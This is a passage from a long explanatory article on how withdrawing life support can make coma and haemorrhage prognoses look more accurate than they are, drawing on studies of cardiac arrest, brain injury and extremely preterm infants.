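The response to pain had a good record partly because some studies calculated its false-positive rate differently. The rate is normally the share of recovering patients who had the bad sign, but Sandroni and D'Arrigo found that some of the studies pooled in 2006 had instead calculated the share of patients with the bad sign who recovered. Suppose 40 of 200 patients recover, and the sign is present in 10 of them and in 120 of the 160 others. The usual calculation gives 10 in 40, or 25%, while the other gives 10 in 130, or 8%. The second method makes common signs look especially good, because their many correct predictions add to the denominator. PROPAC, one of the studies that used the unusual definition, was large enough to strongly affect the pooled result. The later figure of 27% also draws on PROPAC, and it comes from patients who weren't cooled, so cooling can't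 explain it.

Cooling and sedation did distort other results. Cooling makes patients shiver, which works against the treatment, so doctors give them sedatives and often muscle relaxants, which paralyse them. In Storm, Nee and colleagues (2012), *Serial measurement of neuron specific enolase improves prognostication in cardiac arrest patients*, for example, every patient received two sedatives and repeated doses of a muscle relaxant. A cold body clears these drugs more slowly, and a patient who is still paralysed cannot flinch or blink, however healthy their brain. The European panel found that few studies had reported stopping sedation before the examination, and that none had used an objective test to rule out leftover muscle relaxant. Andrea Rossetti and colleagues, whose 2010 abstract Lenzi reprinted with a comment, concluded that doctors should interpret some signs more cautiously in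 cooled patients than the American guideline advised, and suggested relying on at least two bad signs out of four.

Some doctors also made their forecasts too early. *Prognostication after out-of-hospital cardiac arrest, a clinical survey* covered Norwegian intensive care units. All the units made their prognosis within 72 hours of admission, and 74% made it between 24 and 48 hours, when 80% already used cooling. Early signs can mislead even without cooling or continuous sedation. *Anoxic-ischemic encephalopathy* (2005) studied 75 patients who had neither. Of the 18 who lacked one of the normal responses on day 1, 2 regained awareness.

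NSE studies had a different weakness, because researchers often looked for the cut-off that gave no false positives, which is the highest level in any patient who recovered. Such a cut-off makes no errors in the patients used to set it, but a later patient may recover with a higher level. Storm and colleagues found a cut-off of 57 micrograms per litre at 72 hours, but only 11 of their 35 patients had recovered well. The same hospital had seen good recoveries with levels of up to 80 in an earlier group of 97 patients. Across the studies of cooled patients in the 2014 review, the "zero-error" cut-off at 48 hours ranged from 25 to 151.5, partly because laboratory methods differed.

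### Errors in the record

Sedatives, early testing and a bad cut-off all produce wrong forecasts, but withdrawal of life support hides them. If doctors had kept treating everyone, a patient who failed to blink because of a muscle relaxant would have woken up and counted as a false positive. Withdrawal doesn't change the test, but it removes the patients who would have exposed its errors. Cooling and sedation make the test less accurate, while withdrawal reduces the number of errors anyone can see, so together they produce false confidence.

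Records from a hospital in Mannheim, Germany, show how completely withdrawing life support can hide errors. Daun, Ebert and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients*, reviewed 215 coma patients from 2016 to 2021. Neurologists had given 116 of them a poor prognosis, meaning death or a vegetative state. All 116 died in hospital, 113 of them after doctors withdrew life support. Of the other patients, 27 left hospital in a better state than vegetative. The false-positive rate calculated from these records would be 0 in 27. But if 10 of the 113 could have recovered, the true rate would be 10 in 37, or 27%. Daun and colleagues did not claim to have measured the accuracy of the prognoses, which cannot be determined from these data.

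A second group at Mannheim had a "very likely poor" prognosis. Doctors withdrew life support from 38 of these 44 patients, and all 38 died. Of the remaining six, one died, four left hospital in a vegetative state and one left in better condition. Six patients are far too few to estimate how often the forecasts were wrong, but only these six could have revealed an error.

The two causes are hardest to tell apart for the N20 wave. Sedatives and cooling have little effect on evoked potentials, so the test's good record may reflect real accuracy. But the European panel warned that doctors and families were more likely to act on this result than on the physical examination or the EEG. Sandroni, Cavallaro and colleagues (2013), in *Predictors of poor neurological outcome in adult comatose survivors of cardiac arrest*, found that in six of eight studies of evoked potentials in cooled patients, doctors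 had used the result under study to decide whether to withdraw treatment. The test would have the same record whether it was almost never wrong or its mistakes almost always led to withdrawal. Mertens and colleagues cite a statistical estimate of 7.7% for the test's false-positive rate, well above the recorded figures.

In the largest study of evoked potentials in cooled patients, three people with no visible N20 during cooling later recovered. Two specialists re-read the original recordings and judged them too noisy to interpret, which brought the false-positive rate back to zero. The correction may well have been right, and it led to useful advice about electrical interference. But if doctors had withdrawn life support from those three patients, nobody would have had a reason to question the recordings.

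### Which people were blind to the results

Researchers can guard against self-fulfilling predictions by keeping the test result from the doctors who decide on treatment. Mertens and colleagues point out that only 9 of the 73 studies in the 2014 review reported doing so. Two of those nine offered only partial protection. Researchers concealed the evoked potentials recorded during cooling, but if the patient stayed in a coma, they repeated the test and gave the new result to the doctors, who used it. Only 37 of the 73 studies reported a policy for stopping treatment, and in 14 of those the policy relied at least partly on a sign the study was testing.

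An unblinded study cannot measure how many false positives it misses, because the test results affect the outcomes. As in the earlier invented examples, a wrongly flagged patient who dies after treatment is withdrawn counts as a correct prediction. Following more patients or recording their outcomes more carefully will not reveal these errors. Doctors keep treating some flagged patients, which is how researchers learned that the response to pain was unreliable. But as long as doctors withdraw treatment mainly from flagged patients, the recorded false positive rate is only a minimum. This applies to the later figures in the table as well as those from 2006.

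The 2006 guideline gave its best grade of evidence, Class I, only to studies that measured the sign without knowledge of the patient's condition and the outcome without knowledge of the sign. This blinding stops researchers' expectations from skewing their judgment of borderline cases, but it doesn't extend to the treating doctors, so an assessor who doesn't know the test result can still accurately record a death that the result led to.

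Blinding the treating doctors is also difficult. They do the physical examination themselves, so they know its results, and they need to see the EEG because it can reveal treatable seizures. Doctors blinded to one test can also still act on others. Suppose a new test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for ten patients, and six of them also have a bad result on an older test that doctors trust. If doctors withdraw life support from those six and they die, the study will find only four of the new test's ten errors, even though no doctor saw its results. Mertens and colleagues describe this as a way for hidden errors in old tests to carry over to new ones.

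The same problem can make a better test look less accurate. If the new test correctly predicts recovery but the older one leads doctors to withdraw treatment, the patient dies and researchers count the new test's prediction as wrong. They could then adjust the new test until it repeats the older test's mistakes. Mertens and colleagues recommend removing patients from a study as soon as its results inform their treatment. That prevents the new test from directly contaminating the results, but the older test can still do so.

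The European reviews were the first of these assessments to mark studies down heavily for the lack of blinding. The panel rated it a "serious" limitation if the treating team knew the test result, and a "very serious" one if they used it to decide on withdrawal. *Predictors of poor neurological outcome in adult comatose survivors of cardiac arrest* (2013), the part of the review on uncooled patients, covered 50 studies and 2,828 patients. It again reported no false positives for unreactive pupils or a missing N20, but it rated most of the studies as low or very low in quality. The numbers for these two signs had hardly changed since 2006, but they deserved less confidence. The panel still recommended both signs, with the pupils to be combined with the corneal reflex, and advised doctors not to rely on any single test if they could avoid it.

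### What zero errors can rule out

Even if life support is never withdrawn, zero errors in a small study can be weak evidence that a test is accurate. Suppose a test wrongly predicts a poor outcome for 10% of the patients who would recover. In a study with 30 recoveries, the chance that it makes no mistakes is 0.9^30, or about 4%. Zero errors in 30 recoveries is therefore reasonable evidence that the true error rate is below about 10%, but not that it is below 5%, since a test with a 5% error rate would make no mistakes about one time in five. As a rule of thumb, the highest plausible error rate after a study with no errors is 3 divided by the number of recoveries. Lowering that limit to 3% takes about 100 recoveries, which are hard to collect because most patients die in many coma studies.

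The standard 95% interval is slightly wider than this rule suggests. For the 11 good recoveries in the study by Storm and colleagues, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues (2021) had a larger group, with 72 unsedated patients who had a favourable outcome, in *Prognostic value of 'late' electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation*. None of the 72 had an EEG that was almost flat except for regular discharges, which gave an interval of 0 to 6% for the false-positive rate. They also found one favourable outcome among 18 patients whose EEG was almost flat without discharges, and another among 24 patients with an NSE level above 90, nearly three times the 2006 cut-off.

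Levy and colleagues also reported confidence intervals. For the signs with no recoveries, the upper limits ranged from 5% to 20%, so a careful reader in 1985 could have seen that the data did not rule out recovery in patients with those signs.

Pooling many studies narrows the interval, which is how the 2006 guideline arrived at an upper limit of 3%. But the interval accounts only for chance, and it is valid only if errors are visible when they happen. In the previous section's example, the true false-positive rate was 29%, but a hospital that withdrew life support from every flagged patient recorded 0 errors in 50 recoveries, which gives an interval from 0 to 7%. If ten hospitals with the same policy combine their records, they have 0 errors in 500 recoveries, and the interval narrows to between 0 and 0.7%, even though the true rate is still 29%.

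### Did accuracy figures conceal harm for decades?

Throughout the nearly thirty years between the study by Levy and colleagues and the European statement, researchers published error rates of zero. Most of these rates came from studies that had not blinded the treating doctors, and in some of those studies doctors withdrew life support because of the sign being tested. Some patients are also documented to have recovered after showing signs described in the 2006 guideline as invariably bad.

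The harm from these errors has to be inferred. Patients who recovered despite a sign that predicted they would not prove that the signs could be wrong, but the error did not kill those patients. To count the patients it did kill, researchers would need to know how many patients with each sign had treatment withdrawn because of it, and how many of those would have recovered. The accuracy studies could not measure the second number. Multiplying an error rate by the number of withdrawals would not give it either, because doctors rarely relied on one sign, and some patients would have died or refused further treatment anyway. Doctors acted on fallible signs for decades, so it is very likely that some people died who could have recovered well, but these studies do not show whether there were many.

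The weaknesses were never secret. In September 1985, the year the original study appeared, a Dr Black expressed "major reservations" in *JAMA* about using its scheme to predict outcomes. Jorgensen, Rosenberg and Raben (1986), in *Predicting the Outcome From Hypoxic-Ischemic Coma*, added that the data came from three centres with different patients and treatment strategies, and that a seemingly bad sign might be a normal stage of recovery. Their point about treatment strategies comes close to the problem of withdrawal, since a hospital that stops treatment sooner will see fewer recoveries. DeGiorgio, in *Early prognosis in anoxic coma*, warned more directly of the dangers of early prognosis, citing the case of Clarence Herbert, which had changed the care of comatose patients in California, and the case of another patient whom doctors had called hopeless but who had a very different outcome.

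The 2006 guideline also acknowledged the risk of self-fulfilling prophecy. Sandroni and D'Arrigo argue that this acknowledgment barely affected the evidence grades, and that the guideline often rated evidence as high quality even when blinding was inadequate. The official summary of the guideline by Wijdicks and colleagues lists accurate prediction as its potential benefit and "Not stated" under potential harms.

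## Differences between hospitals and doctors treating similar patients

The accuracy studies could not show how many of the patients who died would otherwise have recovered, but comparing hospitals offers a way to estimate this. If two hospitals admit similar patients but one withdraws life support less often, its results show roughly what would have happened to some of the other hospital's patients if they had stayed on life support. This is a natural experiment because where patients fall ill, rather than a researcher, determines which policy they get.

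In the invented example from earlier sections, 20 of every 100 coma patients with the bad sign would recover if doctors kept treating them. At a hospital that withdraws life support from 50 of the 100, 10 recover, and at one that withdraws it from 90, 2 recover. The second hospital has 8 fewer recoveries and 40 more withdrawals. Dividing 8 by 40 gives 20%, the true chance of recovery with continued treatment, although nobody saw what would have happened to those 40 patients.

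The calculation works only if the hospitals' patients have the same prospects and the hospitals differ in nothing else that affects recovery, such as the quality of their surgery. The result also depends on what counts as recovery, since the additional patients who survive at one hospital may all have severe disabilities.

### Brain haemorrhage

The best-known early evidence came from comparing patients rather than hospitals. *Withdrawal of support in intracerebral hemorrhage may lead to self-fulfilling prophecies* (Becker, 2001) covers 87 people with bleeding in the upper part of the brain. Thirty died, 23 of them after doctors withdrew support. Adding withdrawal to a statistical model of the outcome removed the predictive value of every other variable, and Becker concluded that the level of medical support was the most important predictor. A survey of neurologists and neurosurgeons that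 included case presentations also suggested that doctors tended to be too pessimistic when judging patients on arrival.

The model's result is weaker than it sounds. Patients with severe brain injuries die when doctors withdraw support, so any model that includes withdrawal will "predict" most of the deaths. Only 7 of the other 64 patients died, too few to show much about the effect of age or haemorrhage size. The result would have looked the same if doctors had withdrawn support only from patients who were certain to die. The survey is better evidence of undue pessimism, as is Becker's observation that some patients in "poor outcome" categories did reasonably well with aggressive treatment.

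It is also hard to tell whether do-not-resuscitate orders contribute to deaths or only mark patients who were already likely to die. Brizzi, Abul-Kasim and colleagues (2012), in *Early do-not-resuscitate orders in intracerebral haemorrhage*, reviewed the records of 197 patients in Malmö, Sweden, 41% of whom had an order within 48 hours. Within a month, 61% of the patients with an order had died, compared with 14% of the others. However, those with orders were older and less alert, and had larger haemorrhages. Adjusting for such differences cut the odds ratio for death from 9.3 to 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 8.6). So the orders were partly a sign of a bad prognosis, and the remaining association may still reflect things that doctors noticed but researchers could not measure. But 37% of the patients who had an order and survived the first month had a good functional outcome at three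 months, so a bad outcome was not certain for everyone with an order.

A later Swedish study shows how hard it is to adjust for severity. Soomägi, Viktorisson and Sunnerhagen (2023), in *Predictors of do-not-attempt-resuscitation decisions*, followed 307 patients in Gothenburg with large or dangerously placed haemorrhages. The chance of surviving a year was 16% for patients with a do-not-attempt-resuscitation order and 87% for those without one. After adjustment, patients with an order still died at 5.7 times the rate of the others. But their median age was 83, against 68 for the others, and their median score on a standard scale of stroke severity was 21, against 5. With groups this different, the adjusted figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

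Swedish guidelines call for a physiotherapist to assess every stroke patient within 48 hours. Physiotherapists assessed 99% of the Gothenburg patients without a do-not-resuscitate order but only 45% of those with one. Some of the unassessed patients may have died first, but doctors may also have given up on other care as well as resuscitation. Soomägi and colleagues suggest that doctors may intuitively recognise the patients most likely to die early. Their data fit that explanation and a self-fulfilling prognosis equally well.

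Comparing hospitals avoids part of this problem, because a hospital's general readiness to write do-not-resuscitate orders does not depend on how ill a particular patient is. *Hospital usage of early do-not-resuscitate orders and outcome after intracerebral hemorrhage* (Hemphill, Newman and colleagues, 2004) used records of 8,233 patients at 234 Californian hospitals. The share of a hospital's patients with an order in the first 24 hours ranged from 0% to 70%. The researchers compared the number of orders each hospital wrote with the number expected for its mix of patients. If a hospital used orders 10% more often than another with a similar mix, its patients had 13% higher odds of dying in hospital. For a patient with a 40% risk of death, that would mean a risk of about 43%.

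The orders themselves probably caused few of these deaths. Hemphill's commentary *Do-not-resuscitate orders, unintended consequences, and the ripple effect* (2007) describes a hospital's rate of early orders as a proxy for how aggressively it treats patients in general. The hospitals with the highest rates put fewer patients on ventilators, did less brain surgery and discharged patients sooner. Patients with the same resuscitation status also fared differently depending on the hospital. If Hemphill is right, pessimism about some patients can harm others who were never given a poor prognosis.

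Sicker patients could still have been concentrated in some hospitals. Hemphill and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, insurance and several features of the hospital, but not for the size or location of the haemorrhage. They used mechanical ventilation as a stand-in for coma, but hospitals with many do-not-resuscitate orders ventilated fewer patients. A comatose patient who was never ventilated would have appeared less ill in the data than they were, and the analysis could then have wrongly attributed their death to the hospital instead of the haemorrhage. Hemphill doubts that doctors at hospitals with many orders forecast so much better that they were sparing patients from severe disability, but the study measured only deaths in hospital and has no data on disability to test this.

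### Head injuries

Differences in treatment between hospitals are more surprising for injured patients, who are often young and previously healthy. A study of six Canadian trauma centres took a random sample of 120 patients with severe brain injuries from each centre in 2005 and 2006. Hospital mortality ranged from 10.8% to 44.2%. Overall, 70% of the deaths followed withdrawal of life support, with a range of 45% to 87% across centres. Large differences between centres remained after adjustment for age, sex, pupil reaction and level of consciousness. By one statistical measure, these four factors explained 9% of the variation in withdrawal, and adding the centre raised the figure to 22%.

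The death counts allow a rough version of the calculation for the invented hospitals. The centre with the highest share of deaths after withdrawal had 46 such deaths and 7 others, while the centre with the lowest share had 18 and 22. The first therefore had 28 more deaths after withdrawal but only 13 more deaths in total. If the two centres had the same kinds of patients and otherwise gave the same care, about 13 of the 28 would have left hospital alive with continued treatment, and the other 15 would have died anyway.

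That assumption is doubtful. Another of the six centres had only 13 deaths from all causes, fewer than the 22 that occurred without withdrawal at the centre just described. Withdrawal is unlikely to explain the whole gap, so the centres probably also differed in their patients or their treatment. The adjustment left out brain scans, pressure inside the skull and the response to surgery, all of which doctors may have considered before withdrawing life support. A centre might also have recorded fewer deaths because it discharged patients who later died in nursing homes.

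*Hospital mortality, withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy decisions and early secondary brain insults* (Chapalain, Huet and colleagues, 2025) compares years instead of hospitals. It covers 45,684 patients with traumatic brain injuries in intensive care in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Between 2009–2010 and 2023–2024, the share of patients for whom doctors decided to withdraw life support rose from 7.5% to 19.7%, and hospital mortality rose from 25.6% to 35.0%. Deaths after such a decision rose from about 8% to 20% of all patients, while other deaths fell only from about 18% to 15%. If doctors had only been withdrawing treatment from more people who were about to die, other deaths should have fallen by as much as deaths after withdrawal rose.

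The patients had also changed. Their average age rose from 45 to 53, and a standard model that uses age, pupils and movement predicted an increase in mortality from 32.1% to 36.8%, half the actual increase. The rises in mortality and withdrawal of treatment persisted after the researchers adjusted for these and other factors, but they had no brain scans and could not rule out more severe injuries. Low blood oxygen, which can damage an injured brain, also became much more common. Changes in intensive care as a whole are a less likely explanation, because mortality and withdrawal both fell among patients with sepsis or other injuries. Withdrawal also became more common among patients with better predicted outcomes and in specialist neuroscience units, but mortality in those groups did not show the same rise, and this finding is the hardest to reconcile with self-fulfilment. Chapalain and colleagues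 conclude only that self-fulfilling prophecy could be part of the reason for the higher mortality.

In *Clinical outcomes and end-of-life treatment in 596 patients*, Niemeyer, Jochems and colleagues (2024) found no statistically significant difference between two Dutch hospitals in how often doctors withdrew life support from patients with head injuries (18% in Rotterdam and 23% in Utrecht) or in how many of these patients died in hospital (29% and 28%). This is weak evidence against self-fulfilment, because the hospitals withdrew life support at similar rates. Even if half of the additional patients from whom Utrecht withdrew life support could have survived, mortality would have differed by only about 2.5 percentage points, too little to detect with 596 patients.

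The Dutch comparison is more useful as a warning about adjusting for severity. Rotterdam's patients had worse injury scores, although radiologists who did not know the outcomes found similar damage on both hospitals' scans. The scores were probably worse because emergency teams had sedated 84% of Rotterdam's patients before arrival, compared with 40% of Utrecht's. Sedation makes a coma look deeper, which raises the score. Anyone who adjusted for the scores would have concluded that Rotterdam was getting equally good results with sicker patients. Niemeyer and colleagues also report that nearly half of the decisions to withdraw treatment came within 24 hours of the injury. They assume that these patients were almost certain to die or remain unresponsive, but the records cannot confirm this.

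### Infants at the edge of viability

The strongest natural experiment concerns babies born more than three months early. Without treatment they die within hours, and hospitals disagree about whether to treat them. *Between-Hospital Variation in Treatment and Outcomes in Extremely Preterm Infants* (Rysavy, Li and colleagues, 2015) covers 4,987 infants born before 27 weeks of pregnancy at 24 American hospitals. An infant counted as actively treated if staff gave any potentially lifesaving care after birth, such as help with breathing. At 22 weeks, four hospitals treated no infants, while at least a quarter of the hospitals treated all of them. Even after the researchers adjusted for the characteristics of mothers and infants, the hospital of birth accounted for 71% of the variation in treatment at 22 weeks and 38% at 23 weeks.

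| Week of birth | Infants treated | Survival, all infants | Survival, treated infants | Treated infants who survived without moderate or severe impairment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 22% | 5% | 23% | 9% |
| 23 | 72% | 24% | 33% | 16% |
| 24 | 97% | 55% | 57% | 31% |
| 25 | 99.6% | 72% | 72% | 45% |
| 26 | 99.8% | 81% | 82% | 59% |

The parents in Wilkinson's example, whose baby was due at 22 or 23 weeks, could therefore hear that 5% of infants born at 22 weeks survive or that 23% of those treated do, and both would be correct. The lower figure mostly reflects decisions not to treat. Rysavy and colleagues warn that such figures can seem to justify withholding treatment from later infants. Even the higher figure does not quite tell the parents their baby's chances with treatment, because staff did not choose at random which infants to treat. Among infants born at 23 weeks, for example, 68%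 of those treated had been exposed before birth to steroids, which improve a premature baby's chances, compared with 26% of those not treated.

Comparing hospitals deals with some of this selection. After adjustment for birth weight, steroids and other factors, the hospital of birth accounted for 13% of the variation in survival among infants born at 22 or 23 weeks. When the researchers added each hospital's treatment rate to the model, that share fell to 3%. Treatment rates thus explained 78% of the variation in survival attributed to the hospital of birth.

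The study also followed the children until about age two, so it could address the objection about disability. Hospitals that treated more infants had more survivors both with and without impairments. Treatment rates explained 75% of the difference between hospitals in survival without severe impairment, but only 41% of the difference in survival without moderate or severe impairment. Among treated infants born at 23 weeks, about half of the survivors had a moderate or severe impairment. More treatment therefore saved some children who did well, but whether that justified treating all the infants depends on how parents weigh the other outcomes. *Intensity of perinatal care for extremely preterm babies* found that French hospitals that gave more intensive care to babies born before 27 weeks also had better survival, with no difference in later movement, sight and hearing.

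*Neonatal Outcome and Treatment Perspectives of Preterm Infants* recounts that mortality in Sweden between 2004 and 2007 varied widely between regions for infants born at 22 to 24 weeks, but not for those born at 25 or 26 weeks. This suggests that regions that treat the smallest infants don't simply have better hospitals, because better hospitals should also do better with infants whom everyone treats. *Changes in perinatal management and outcomes of extremely preterm infants* adds that the differences were especially large for deaths in the first 12 hours, when a decision not to treat would take effect. Quality still matters, since adjusted survival ranged from 42% to 70% among the American hospitals that treated every infant born at 24 weeks.

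### What the differences prove

Doctors can disagree about prognosis even when the patient is the same. For *Variability in physician prognosis and recommendations after intracerebral hemorrhage* (2016), Zahuranec, Fagerlin and colleagues gave 742 neurologists and neurosurgeons written descriptions of patients with brain haemorrhages. The doctors' predictions of death within 30 days varied widely. Written cases leave out much of what a doctor sees at the bedside, but they rule out the possibility that some doctors had sicker patients.

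Real decisions also vary with factors other than brain damage. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments*, reviewed 81 studies of severe brain injury. Older patients were more likely to have life support withdrawn, even after accounting for injury severity, and most of the American studies that examined race found withdrawal more common among white patients. Withdrawal also varied with insurance, the individual doctor and hospital policies. Families' wishes may account for some of this variation, but Rysavy and colleagues could not tell whether family preferences or hospital culture explained the differences they found.

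The differences between hospitals show that the same patient could be treated in one place and not in another, for reasons other than the patient's condition. They also make it very likely that some premature infants who died untreated would have lived with treatment. The same is plausible for adults with brain injuries, but the sizes of the effects are uncertain because the measures of severity are crude.

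Even a perfect comparison would give only an average for the patients hospitals disagree about. It could show that 13 of 28 would have survived, but not which 13, and it would provide no evidence about patients whom every hospital gives up on. The American hospitals recorded 129 infants born before 22 weeks, and all of them died within 12 hours. Only two had received active treatment, so those deaths are almost no evidence of what treatment could have achieved.

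## Patients whose life support was continued

Researchers can test bad forecasts more directly than by comparing hospitals if they follow patients who received one but whose doctors kept treating them, and count how many recovered. Studies of this kind found that a widely used score for brain haemorrhage was far too pessimistic, but that the best combinations of tests in patients comatose after cardiac arrest made almost no visible errors.

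### The ICH Score under full treatment

ICH stands for intracerebral haemorrhage, or bleeding inside the brain. The ICH Score is a sum of points that a doctor can work out soon after the patient arrives. Some points come from the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (no response) to 15 (fully alert). A patient who scores 3 or 4 gets 2 points, and one who scores 5 to 12 gets 1. The doctor adds one point for each of the following: an age of 80 or older, a haemorrhage of at least 30 cubic centimetres, blood in the brain's fluid-filled ventricles, and bleeding that began in the brainstem or cerebellum. An 82-year-old with a coma score of 10 and a 40 cubic centimetre haemorrhage in the upper brain that has reached the ventricles therefore has 4 points.

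*The ICH score* (2001) derived these points from the records of patients seen at the University of California, San Francisco, in 1997 and 1998. Within 30 days, 13% of the patients with 1 point had died, 26% of those with 2, 72% of those with 3 and 97% of those with 4. All 26 patients with no points survived, and all 6 with 5 points died. *External validation of the ICH score* tested the score on 175 patients from two other Californian medical centres and found that it ranked them about as well as it had ranked the original group. But the score did not account for decisions to limit treatment, so it could have looked accurate merely because these hospitals made such decisions for the same kinds of patients.

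Morgenstern, Zahuranec and colleagues (2015), in *Full medical support for intracerebral hemorrhage*, tested the score at five American hospitals whose practice was to offer full treatment for at least five days. The researchers included Hemphill, first author of the original paper on the score. They enrolled 109 patients who had coma scores of 12 or less and no plan to limit treatment during those five days. The score predicted about 55 deaths (50%) within 30 days, but 22 patients died (20.2%), a difference of 29.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 21.5 to 37.7). Mortality might have been even lower under uninterrupted treatment, because 25 of the patients received do-not-resuscitate orders and 17 moved to comfort care during their stay.

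Patients with more points died more often, so the score ranked them sensibly, but the risks it predicted were too high at every level the researchers could assess. As in the theoretical examples, checking calibration revealed an error that checking the ranking did not. After 90 days, 32 patients could at least walk without another person's help. About nine of them had started with 3 or 4 points, including two with a predicted 97% chance of dying within a month.

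### How much of the gap was self-fulfilment?

Do-not-resuscitate orders may not account for the whole 30 points. Even at hospitals chosen for their commitment to full treatment, 148 of 417 otherwise suitable patients received such an order before the fifth day and were therefore not enrolled. They were older than the enrolled patients (73 versus 62) and in deeper comas. If all 148 died within a month, adding the 22 deaths in the study would give 170 deaths among 257 patients, or 66%. Mortality was 65% among patients with similar coma scores in the group used to develop the score.

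On that assumption, the score was about right for the two groups together, but how to interpret this depends on why the 148 died. If nothing could have saved them, the study recruited the patients who were more likely to live. If many could have lived, the score was accurate only because doctors and families stopped life support early. Comparing each patient with the forecast for their own score gives some protection against selection, as Morgenstern and colleagues argue, but the points are coarse. A coma score of 5 adds the same single point as a coma score of 12, and a patient aged 79 gets no more points for age than one aged 40.

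Treatment had also improved since the 1990s. *The Intracerebral Hemorrhage Score* (McCracken, Lovasik and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 554 patients treated at two large academic hospitals between 2010 and 2014. Mortality was 49% among patients with 3 points and 71% among those with 4, well below the original 72% and 97%, even though withdrawal of life support preceded 56.6% of the deaths. If the patients of Morgenstern and colleagues with 3 or 4 points had died at these newer rates, and the others at the original rates, about 39% would have died instead of 50%. Full treatment and the selection of patients would then have to account for the remaining gap of about 19 percentage points. This estimate is rough because the two groups of hospitals may have differed in other ways. The gap was larger among patients who had not been transferred from other hospitals, which does not fit another possible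 explanation, that transferred patients were hardier.

Many of the survivors were seriously disabled. Of the 107 patients whom the researchers could follow for 90 days, 29 had died, 23 were bedridden and needed constant care, and another 23 had moderately severe disability. Together, 49% had died or were bedridden, almost exactly the death rate the score had predicted. *The Intracerebral Hemorrhage Score: Changing Perspectives on Mortality and Disability* reports a similar pattern. Mortality was below the original figures for low and moderate scores, but among patients with 2 points, 51% died or were left severely disabled, compared with an original death rate of 26%.

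A doctor who regards a bedridden life as no better than death might therefore say that the score was not far wrong. But that is a judgement for the patient, and the score doesn't mention disability. A family told that there is a 72% chance of death will also not learn from it that some patients improve slowly. In the study by Morgenstern and colleagues, the number with a good outcome doubled from 16 after 30 days to 32 after 90, while the number who were bedridden fell from 41 to 23. (Later researchers began to take early limits on care into account when building new forecasts, as NEJM Clinician describes.)

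### Cardiac arrest where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

The best evidence on cardiac arrest comes from South Korea and parts of Italy, where doctors usually continue life support even when the tests look bad. It concerns a European forecasting algorithm from 2020 that requires two bad signs, whereas the early studies often treated one as decisive.

The algorithm applies to patients who are still unconscious at least 72 hours after the arrest, once sedatives and muscle relaxants have worn off. Their best response to pain must be no better than an abnormal bending of the limbs. Doctors then look for six bad signs:

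- no pupil or corneal reflexes
- no N20 wave on either side
- a "highly malignant" EEG, meaning one that is almost flat or shows burst suppression
- an NSE level above 60 micrograms per litre
- status myoclonus
- extensive damage on a brain scan

A patient with at least two of these is likely to have a poor outcome. The 2015 version of the algorithm accepted either absent reflexes or an absent N20 on its own.

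*External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* (Youn, Park and colleagues, 2022) applied these rules to a Korean registry of 1,373 patients. Doctors had withdrawn life support from only 12 of them, and the researchers excluded those 12. On the fourth day, 660 patients were still unconscious and not sedated. Six months later, 108 of them could live independently, 101 were severely disabled or in a vegetative state, and 451 had died. The algorithm had predicted a poor outcome for none of the 108 and for 58% of the other 552. The large number of severely disabled survivors supports the claim that doctors kept treating patients with a poor outlook.

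Some signs were much less reliable alone. The NSE cut-off wrongly flagged 3 of the 56 recovering patients who had the test, and CT scans wrongly flagged 9 of 99. Half of the recovering patients had their scan within 38 minutes, and Youn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which scans taken after 24 hours were more reliable.

None of the 108 patients who recovered had two bad signs, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because doctors ordered tests as they saw fit. Only 18 of the 108 had an evoked-potential test, and only 43 had an EEG that the researchers could use. A patient without a test cannot have a bad result on it, so missing tests made two bad signs less likely. Zero errors in 108 recoveries would normally put the upper limit of the false-positive rate at 3.4%. For the combination of an absent N20 and high NSE, the limit was 30.8% because few recovering patients had both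 tests.

*Does a combination of ≥2 abnormal tests vs. the ERC-ESICM stepwise algorithm*, by Scarpino, Lolli and colleagues, covers 210 patients from Italian hospitals that continued treatment for everyone except those who were brain-dead. These data have fewer gaps, since almost 90% of patients had results for every test under study. At six months, 46 patients had recovered well. Requiring at least two abnormal tests wrongly predicted a poor outcome for none of the 46 (the upper confidence limit was 8%) and correctly predicted it for 80 of the 164 who did badly (49%). The 2015 ERC-ESICM algorithm identified more of those who did badly (63%), but it also wrongly predicted a poor outcome for 3 of the 46 who recovered.

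All three errors came from unreactive pupils, one of the signs that had still looked reliable in the earlier accuracy studies. Scarpino and colleagues suspect leftover sedatives, especially opioids, which shrink the pupils and make their reaction hard to see. In another study, five recovering patients seemed to have no pupil reaction, but an automated device detected their pupils moving by about a quarter of a millimetre.

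"No errors" here means that nobody with two bad signs returned to an independent life, not that they all died. In *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025) followed up some of the Korean and Italian patients with two or more bad signs. After six months, 20 of 133 Koreans and 17 of 69 Italians were alive, all with severe disability. A forecast of death would have been wrong for about one patient in five, which matters to anyone who would accept life with severe disability.

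### Retesting in the second week

The Korean and Italian studies mostly relied on tests from the first few days, but a German study published in July 2026 shows how much can change in the following week. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 people who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest, even though doctors had stopped their sedatives. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 could walk unaided, 25 were alive with worse disability, and 43 had died.

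The table gives the results of each patient's last test in the first 7 days and in the first 14 days. The researchers used a stricter NSE cut-off of 90.

| Bad sign | Recovered patients wrongly flagged within 7 days | Recovered patients wrongly flagged within 14 days | Patients with a poor outcome correctly flagged within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pupil or corneal reflexes | 5 of 29 (17%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 16 of 65 (25%) |
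| Highly malignant EEG | 2 of 19 (10.5%) | 0 of 20 | 24 of 55 (44%) |
| No N20 wave | 0 of 16 | 0 of 20 | 3 of 41 (7%) |
| NSE of 90 or more | 0 of 32 | 0 of 33 | 7 of 67 (10%) |

The errors disappeared because patients changed between tests. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first result from the two weeks instead of the last, the false-positive rate went back up to 18% for the reflexes and 10% for the EEG. According to the studies they cite, most withdrawals happen about 3 to 10 days after the arrest, so many families decide before repeat tests could correct the first results.

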